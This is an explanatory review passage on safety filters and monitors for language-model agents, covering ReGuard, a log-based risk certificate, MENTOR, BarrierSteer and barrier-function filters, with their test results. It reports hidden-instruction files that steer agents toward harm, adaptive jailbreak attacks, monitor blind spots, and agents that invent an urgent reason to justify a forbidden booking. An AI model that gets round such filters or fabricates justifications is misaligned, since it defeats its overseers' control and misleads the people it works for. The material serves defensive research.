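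No one can check every possible failure state, so in practice the condition needs a statistical test. If engineers encode 300 randomly chosen failures and none has a code in Z, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such failures do. The test covers only the kinds of failure in the sample, and it may miss a rare failure that a policy later learns to reach. Baheri and Wei summarise an agent's transcript as a short list of facts. That list is also a code, so a certificate built on it depends on whether those facts separate harmful states from harmless ones.

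## Do these methods work for language-model agents?

These methods work in small simulated environments, where safety filters have stopped language-model agents from crashing cars and destroying files. There is much less evidence from real use. In every case, engineers first had to describe the agent's situation in a form the filter could use, which is easy for a shopping budget and very hard for a conversation about someone's health.

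### Defining the state, the failures and the consequences

A car's safe set follows from the gap ahead of it, its speed and the strength of its brakes. For an agent that reads and writes text, a designer has to define a state, a failure set and a model of what each action does.

Pandya and colleagues separate the state of the world, such as a user's bank balance, from the agent's own state z. The agent sees only text, such as the code of a web page, and z encodes its recent observations and actions. Its action is a string of text, which then changes the world. For example, "Steer left" becomes a turning rate or, if the agent only gives advice, whatever the driver does after reading it. The agent's safe set contains every z from which some policy keeps the world out of the failure set forever.

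This definition works only if z is enough to tell whether the world has failed. Suppose the user's budget is $50 and a page lists goods for $46 without the delivery charge. If delivery may cost from $0 to $10, the same z is consistent with both an order within the budget and one over it. A cautious filter has to treat placing the order as unsafe until the agent finds out the charge.

Some failures are harder to define than others. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. It must not transfer more than a set amount to any recipient in one day, or send anything after the user revokes its access. A program can check both rules exactly, with a counter and a record of the revocation. The assistant must also never email personal data to an unapproved recipient. To enforce this rule, the program needs a judge, usually another model, that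 can recognise personal data but will sometimes miss it. If the judge misses 2% of violations independently and the assistant attempts 50, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%.

Ray also proves that a filter that allows or blocks each irreversible action before it happens can enforce only rules that an agent breaks at an identifiable moment. Such a filter cannot enforce "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation", because if it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed. It can instead enforce a rule that, after a payment, the agent may do nothing else until it has sent the confirmation.

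Researchers have tried building the model of consequences from simulators, from logs of past runs and from written manuals.

### ReGuard: learning from simulated outcomes

Pandya and colleagues built a guardrail called ReGuard by training Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, in a simulator. After each action, the simulator returns the margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The model uses the discounted safety Bellman equation to learn to estimate the safety value of each token (a word or part of a word) that it could write next. These estimates provide both a monitor and a fallback policy. When the monitor rejects another agent's action, ReGuard writes a replacement. It combines its safety estimates with the probabilities an ordinary language model assigns to each token, so that the text stays fluent. ReGuard doesn't need access to the other agent's parameters.

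In the main test, a simulated car had to pass obstacles without hitting them or leaving the road. Each model read a description of the car's position, heading and surroundings, and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows how often the car reached its goal safely when the model chose every action. Some runs ended with neither success nor failure.

| Model in control | Success | Failure |
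|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on an AI judge's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |

ReGuard lost only eight percentage points by working from text instead of the true state. Its lead over GPT-5 is less informative because ReGuard, unlike GPT-5, had trained in this simulator, and GPT-5 used very little reasoning.

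Pandya and colleagues also tested when a monitor needs to intervene. They trained a version of LlamaGuard, a guardrail model, to reject an action if the next state would be a failure. Agents succeeded no more often with this monitor than without it. The monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it rejected an action, whereas a real car would have kept moving.

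Giving the monitor a good recovery policy barely helped. The policy had succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it controlled the entire run, but when the one-step monitor decided when to trigger it, it took over too late. The running example has the same problem. At 20 m/s, coasting for half a second covers 10 m, so a one-step monitor allows coasting until the gap is below 10 m. Even if the car then brakes fully, it hits the traffic at more than 15 m/s.

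ReGuard's own monitor is also unreliable, flagging only 56% of the actions from which its fallback policy would fail to recover. It wrongly rejected only about 1% of the actions from which recovery was possible. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates the fallback's ability to recover, and the discount used in training biases it in this direction. The safety filter theorem requires the monitor to approve only actions from which the fallback works, so the theorem does not apply to ReGuard.

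### Eight shopping carts and a simulated driver

The second test used a simulated shopping site, where the agent had to bring a cart below a $50 budget and could remove at most five items before checkout. An early mistake can make success impossible here too. Suppose the items in a cart cost $20, $15, $12, $10, $10, $8 and $5, a total of $80, and the agent may remove only two. Removing the two most expensive items brings the total to $45. If the agent removes the $5 item first, the lowest total it can reach is $55.

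ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The small Llama models succeeded with four or five. With so few carts, the test is weak evidence that ReGuard is better than models without special training. ReGuard's tie with GPT-4o also suggests that some safety tasks may not need a specially trained filter.

In the third test, another language model played a driver, and ReGuard could only give it advice. One version of the driver had no particular personality, while another followed advice only if it seemed urgent. When ReGuard gave advice at moments it classified as dangerous, the success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2% for the first driver and from 26.4% to 41.6% for the second. ReGuard learned to adapt its wording, for instance by stressing the danger and writing the recommended action in capitals for the second driver.

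ReGuard's prompt contained the correct action, calculated by the filter with access to the true state. The test therefore shows that ReGuard can persuade a simulated driver, but gives little evidence about whether it can work out what to advise. A real driver may also read the message too late, or start to ignore a system that interrupts at more than 60% of steps, as ReGuard did.

Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that reports safety outcomes reliably, which many tasks lack. ReGuard also learns one fixed definition of failure, so it may need retraining for a user who wants to avoid debt rather than stay within a monthly budget. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) aims to develop filters whose behaviour depends on a specification in words.

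### A certificate built from logs

Baheri and Wei use records of earlier tasks to calculate an upper limit on the probability that an agent causes irreversible harm during a task. They do this without using a simulator or training a model. The limit applies to any language model behind their filter.

An engineer first describes the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts and lists the types of tool call the agent can make. One of the available actions is to halt and hand control to a person. The method then makes four assumptions:

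- The current facts and the next action determine the probabilities of the next set of facts, so earlier history adds nothing. This is the Markov assumption.
- Harm is permanent, so a system that has entered an unsafe state stays there.
- The agent can always halt, and halting is safe.
- The environment responds to a given call in the same way whichever model made it.

The engineer also lists every possible result of each call, but doesn't need to know how likely each one is, because the frequencies come from the logs. For each combination of state and action, Baheri and Wei decide in advance how many observations n to use, take the first n from the logs and discard the rest. Fixing n matters because an agent's earlier results affect which situations it visits later, so the number of logged observations depends on what they show.

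Observed frequencies differ from true probabilities by chance, so the next step builds a confidence set C(s, a) around each set of frequencies. It contains every probability distribution whose total absolute difference from the observed frequencies is at most

β = √((2/n) ln((2^k − 2)R/δ)).

Here k is the number of possible results, R is the number of combinations whose result is uncertain, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one confidence set misses the truth. Probability moved from one result to another counts twice in the total difference, so at most β/2 can move to a worse result.

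Suppose a call has two possible results, one of them harmful, and no harm appears in the logs. With R = 100 and δ = 5%, the method still allows a probability of harm of up to 3.2% after 4,000 observations, and up to 20% after 100. If the logs contain fewer observations than planned, it allows any probability up to 100%.

The method then calculates the worst risk over the whole task. Let W be the highest probability of harm within k remaining steps. Unlike the safety value function, W is better when it is lower. It is 1 in unsafe states and 0 once the agent has halted. In other states, W₀ is 0, and for each further step

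W_k(s) = max over permitted a of max over q in C(s, a) of Σ q(s′)W_(k−1)(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The first maximum covers the worst model that could be in control, and the second covers the worst environment consistent with the logs. If an agent can repeat the call from the example ten times, a worst-case chance of 3.2% per call becomes about 28% for the task.

The final step produces a list of permitted actions for each state. The algorithm starts by permitting every action, then removes them one at a time until the risk from the starting state is within a chosen budget ε. It favours removing actions whose removal greatly reduces the risk and that an agent would rarely need for the task. It never removes halting, and the risk is zero if halting is the only action left, so the algorithm always meets the budget, although the remaining actions may be too few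 for the agent to finish its task.

The theorem states that, with confidence 1 − δ, any controller that follows the list causes harm during the task with probability at most ε. The controller may remember the whole conversation, act randomly or try to cause harm. An operator can therefore replace the language model without recalculating the certificate.

### Testing the certificate

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid with a forbidden block in the middle, where they could calculate the true risk exactly. With a budget of 10%, one filter had a certified risk of at most 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. In 200 repetitions with other sets of logs, the true risk never exceeded the certified limit. Because the filter was cautious, it forbade 50.5% of the combinations of state and action. It would have forbidden 25.5% if it could have used the observations that the method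 discards.

The second environment was a simulated file system in which an agent had to make an authorised change to a protected directory. The state recorded whether the agent was in that directory, could write files, had confirmation, and had issued a destructive call. Harm required two steps, such as gaining write access to the directory before confirmation and then changing a file there. The logs came from 4,000 episodes in which a competent scripted agent never took such a sequence of steps.

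Baheri and Wei compared their filter with a plug-in filter, which treats the observed frequencies as exact. Since the logs contained no harm, the plug-in filter certified zero risk and forbade nothing. An adversarial controller behind it caused harm every time. A certificate designed only for the scripted agent failed in the same way. Forbidding every combination that appeared fewer than ten times was safe but ruled out 80.2% of all combinations. Baheri and Wei's own filter stopped the adversary by forbidding only 4.2%.

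The filter could guard against harm that never appeared in the logs because the engineers had included harmful results in their list of possible results. If they had left one out, the certificate could have been wrong no matter how many logs they collected.

They then tested seven controllers with the same filter for 150 episodes each. The controllers were the scripted agent and two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 language models. One version always chose the most likely next word, and the other chose partly at random. In 39 of the 150 episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction meant to make the agent cause harm. The table shows results for the scripted agent and the versions without random choices.

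| Controller | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

One of the versions with random choices was unsafe in 84.7% of episodes without the filter. With the filter, none of the seven controllers had an unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes. Each controller ran for only 150 of those episodes, so its true rate of unsafe outcomes could still be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence.

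The 3B model's success rose because the filter prompted the model for another call after blocking a forbidden one. The model tended to try to change permissions before it had confirmation, and when the filter blocked that call, it often went back for the confirmation. A filter that halted at the first forbidden call would have ended those episodes. The 1.5B model also began with the forbidden call every time, but all its episodes ended in a safe halt without completing the task.

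This behaviour illustrates a more general result. Ray proves that once blocking changes what an agent proposes next, neither a judge's scores on fixed examples nor recordings of the agent without the filter are enough to predict how safe and useful the agent and filter will be together. Researchers have to run the agent with the filter in place or model how it responds to being blocked.

### What if the state leaves out an important fact?

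The certificate depends on the Markov assumption. If the state omits whether someone has confirmed a change, for example, the same write call may be harmless in one episode and harmful in another, but the filter treats both calls the same way.

Baheri and Wei tested the assumption by checking whether the previous state helps to predict the next one when the current state and action are known. They found no sign of this in any of the 160 combinations they could test on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they deleted the fact about confirmation, which is a serious omission, the test detected a problem in four of the seven combinations with enough data.

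Baheri and Wei say that the test can refute a choice of facts but never prove that the resulting state is complete. The test covers only situations in the logs and checks only for dependence on the previous state, so it could miss the effect of an event from ten steps earlier that left no trace in that state.

They also calculate the cost of a small violation. If hidden history can change the probabilities of the next state by a total absolute difference of at most η, the certified risk for a task of T steps may rise by

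Tη/2.

With T = 10, η must be below 0.002 to keep this increase under one percentage point, and the test cannot measure anything that small. In the file system, the largest measured difference was 0.08, and randomly shuffling the data often produced differences of similar size. If the true η were 0.08, the formula would add as much as 40 percentage points to the certified risk. The certificate therefore relies on an engineer's argument that the facts are sufficient, with the test as a check for large mistakes.

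### Turning a written manual into a filter

Organisations often already have manuals that set out the rules for a task. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns such manuals into filters for agents that use tools. In its example, an agent that books business trips must check the distance before booking, may not book a flight for distances under 500 km, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available.

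Language models translate the manual into formal rules about the order of events and the permitted details of each call. A program then turns the rules about order into a game in which the agent chooses a call and the environment chooses its result. A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable. The game accounts for future violations in the same way as the viability kernel, but also requires the agent to finish the task. Booking nothing wouldn't break any prohibition, but the agent may not declare itself done while the requested booking is missing.

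The filter also recommends a next step. If the agent tries to book before checking the distance, the filter blocks the call and returns an instruction to check first. Without such advice, an agent may repeat a blocked call until it runs out of attempts. Anand and colleagues found that unfiltered agents often invented an urgent reason for booking business class or never booked anything. Across three benchmarks covering eight kinds of task, the filter raised small open-weight models' compliance above that of unfiltered proprietary models.

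The weak point is the translation. One language model writes the formal rules, another writes test cases from the manual, and the two revise their work until they agree or reach a limit. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not prove that the rules capture every requirement. While the agent works, another language model translates the task and some of the tools' replies into events that the filter can track. If it records a 700 km trip as 70 km, the filter will enforce the wrong rule even though the filter itself is working correctly.

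### Barrier functions inside the model

Some researchers apply control theory to a language model's internal calculations instead of its actions. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which influences what it writes next. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, which treats writing as a trajectory of hidden states and uses a barrier function to keep the trajectory in a region associated with safe text.

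One method trains a small neural network b to output zero or more for hidden states from safe responses and a negative number for those from unsafe ones. Each hidden state gets the label of its whole response, so the hidden states of a harmful response's harmless opening words are labelled unsafe too. The network can therefore learn to predict that a response will become harmful before any harmful words appear.

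Let z(t) be the hidden state at token t. When the barrier condition fails, BarrierSteer chooses a corrected movement u by solving

minimise ‖u − (z(t) − z(t−1))‖² subject to ∇b(z(t)) · u ≥ −αb(z(t)),

and replaces the hidden state with z(t−1) + u. This is the same calculation as in a vehicle's safety filter, except that the filter can move the state in any direction it likes.

Suppose the hidden state is a single number and b(z) = z. The model moves from 0.5 to −0.1, which is outside the safe region. With α = 0.01, u must be at least 0.001, so the corrected state is 0.501 and the filter removes the move towards the unsafe region. With α = 1, the corrected state is 0.6. A higher α made the car's filter more permissive, but it makes this filter stronger because b is negative here, so a higher α requires a faster return to the safe region.

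Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on four models with adversarial prompts, which try to make a model produce harmful content. Nine of the ten kinds of attack in the test also appeared in the training data, but with different harmful requests. The tenth, which adapts to the defence, appeared only in the test. The table shows each rate before and after BarrierSteer.

| Model | Harmful replies, nine known attacks | Harmful replies, adaptive attack | Harmless requests refused |
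|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% | 28% → 32% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% | 27.6% → 29.4% |

BarrierSteer nearly eliminated harmful replies to the known attacks, but its results against the adaptive attack were much less consistent. For Gemma-2, they averaged 53%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between training runs.

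General knowledge scores barely changed, but Qwen2's score on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9% to 13%. Weaker steering and several competing methods produced the same drop, so the cause may be something they share rather than the barrier function. With much stronger steering (α = 1), the adaptive attack succeeded against Qwen2 only 2.7% of the time, but the model refused 76.9% of harmless requests and its general knowledge score fell from 55.7% to 37.8%.

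The method can also combine several barriers. Tran and colleagues trained one for each of 14 kinds of harmful content and merged them with a smooth function whose value never exceeds that of the smallest barrier. In a separate test with Qwen2, a single barrier reduced the rate of harmful replies from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%. The correction has a formula, so computing it takes only 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 milliseconds for an earlier method that searches for a correction step by step.

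### Keeping a distance from the threshold

An ordinary barrier function allows a system to come arbitrarily close to the edge of the safe set. In text generation, a small classifier error could then put the text outside the safe set. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a filter that keeps the text at least a fixed distance from the edge.

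Let h be a toxicity threshold minus the text's current toxicity score, so that h is zero at the threshold, and let ε be the distance to maintain. The filter uses a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as h approaches ε. One version is

V(h) = ln(h/(h − ε)).

With ε = 0.1, V is about 0.4 at h = 0.3, 1.1 at h = 0.15 and 2.4 at h = 0.11. Whenever h is below a chosen target distance, the filter requires V to fall, which moves the text away from the threshold. Under the theorem's assumptions, h never drops below the lower of its starting value and the target.

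Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a toy transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) with two tokens, each a point on a circle. The threshold was 0.5, ε was 0.1 and the target distance was 0.3. They compared the filter with an ordinary barrier filter in 150 runs.

| Measure | Ordinary barrier filter | Barrier Lyapunov filter |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that crossed the threshold | 0% | 0% |
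| Runs that came closer than ε | not reported | 1.3% |
| Median closest approach | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Average control effort | 0.43 | 24.2 |
| Runs that crossed under a moderate disturbance | 55% | 18% |

The new filter kept a much larger distance, but used 56 times as much control effort. Two of its 150 runs came closer than ε, although the theorem rules this out. Singh and colleagues suggest that this happened because the theorem assumes continuous corrections, while the simulation makes them at separate moments. The theorem also doesn't limit the size of the corrections, and in a real language model, large enough corrections could turn the text into nonsense. Singh and colleagues state that their results establish nothing about deployed models.

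### A safe region of text is not a safe set of outcomes

Both methods define safety by a classifier's score, so their safe set is a region in the model's representation of text rather than a set of states from which some policy can avoid harm in the world. Even a perfect classifier of harmful text would accept advice to microwave popcorn in any bowl, but a child who followed it using a metal bowl could start a fire.

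A classifier can also be too restrictive. A medical chatbot may need to describe the symptoms of poisoning in detail, and a classifier trained to avoid the subject could steer the chatbot away from advice that would save a life.

BarrierSteer's theorem covers the language model's hidden state and assumes a simplified local model of how that state changes. Tran and colleagues say that the theorem holds only if the learned barrier captures the intended property, and that it provides no strict worst-case guarantee for the text. BarrierSteer is best understood as a fast, adjustable content filter, useful where the text itself is the harm. When harm depends on what a user or a computer does next, preventing it requires a model of those consequences, which both ReGuard and the certificate by Baheri and Wei have.

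### Harms without a clear boundary

Social harms are especially hard to define as a failure set. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, point out that a series of individually acceptable replies can lead a system into an inappropriate role or gradually make a person more upset. In one example, a user tells a mental-health support agent that nobody would care if they disappeared. The agent replies sympathetically and suggests that the user get some rest and return to the subject tomorrow. A check of this reply alone might approve it, although the user may need help immediately.

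One proposed method adds an observer that scores each reply against explicit rules before the user sees it. For instance, if the user's estimated frustration is high, the reply may need an empathy score of at least 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.05, the observer accepts a reply that scores 0.47 but rejects one that scores 0.21 and has the model generate another. Some rules use features of the whole conversation, such as whether the system has repeatedly ignored signs of distress.

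Ramnauth and colleagues have used this approach for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. Most other work in this area lacks such real deployments. But the scores measure how a reply sounds rather than its effect on the reader. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that the framework offers no absolute formal guarantee, because the observer has to estimate the person's state and social norms are hard to express as rules. They suggest simulating a few turns ahead, which would bring the observer closer to a safety value function but would require a reliable model of the person.

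### Is halting always safe?

Baheri and Wei's certificate assumes that halting is safe in every state where harm has not yet occurred. Their file system is designed to make this true, but it is not true for an agent that has moved half of a customer database or cancelled a patient's old prescription without ordering the new one. Handing control to a person helps only if someone is available and has time to act.

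An engineer can model some of these cases. The state could record whether a database move is in progress, and halting during the move could lead to an unsafe state. But a filter that permits only halting might then carry some risk, and the algorithm would no longer be guaranteed to find an acceptable list. The agent would need a fallback other than halting, such as restoring the original database, and the engineer would need evidence that the fallback works from every state where the filter might need it. The filter would also have to check before the move begins that the agent can finish or reverse it.

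ReGuard avoids this problem in principle by learning a recovery policy, although its monitor often overestimates how well that policy works. MENTOR instead blocks the agent from stopping while a required step is unfinished. This suits a travel booking better than an emergency in which stopping is safest.

### Larger tasks and stronger models

The test environments are much smaller than those of real work. Baheri and Wei's file system has four yes-or-no facts and six actions, which give 96 combinations of state and action. With 20 facts and the same six actions, there would be about 6.3 million, and observing each 4,000 times would require 25 billion logged steps. Many combinations would never occur in practice, and some need no data because they have only one possible result. Even so, a general office assistant that handles email, payments and files would need a much more compact description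 of its state. Baheri and Wei propose learning one from data, which would have to be separate from the data used for the certificate.

Most of the tested models are also old. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so it is unclear how well the ReGuard and BarrierSteer results carry over to newer models. Baheri and Wei's guarantee carries over better because their theorem covers the worst possible controller. As long as the theorem's assumptions hold, a more capable model cannot exceed the certified risk.

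But a more capable model may find actions whose effects the engineer did not anticipate. Suppose the filter classifies writing a text file as harmless, and the agent saves a script that deletes a database when another program later runs it. Although the agent took only permitted actions, the state did not record the scheduled script, and the list of possible results did not include deletion. Baheri and Wei state that the certificate remains valid only while the environment, interface, permissions, chosen facts and definition of harm stay the same. Narrow permissions, such as preventing the agent from saving files where other programs can run them, make these conditions easier to meet.

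Physical machines that use a language model don't have to rely on a safe set of text. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, Du and Chan (2026) recommend using the language model as a slow supervisor that sets goals or limits, while a fast conventional controller keeps the machine safe. In a car, the language model might choose a route or a target speed, and the safety filter would calculate braking from the measured gap and speed. If the language model controlled the brakes itself and took two seconds to respond, a car travelling at 20 m/s would cover 40 m before it began to slow, so it would need a gap of 65 m instead of 25 m.

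Du and Chan treat a language model's errors as disturbances and outline how a bound on their size could lead to a bound on the machine's behaviour, much like input-to-state safety. They present this as a template for future proofs, because researchers rarely have a justified bound on how wrong a language model can be. They also find that systems that give the language model more capability often have weaker formal assurances. In the slow-supervisor design, a wrong target speed need not cause a collision, as long as the filter can override it and has a correct model of the brakes and the road.
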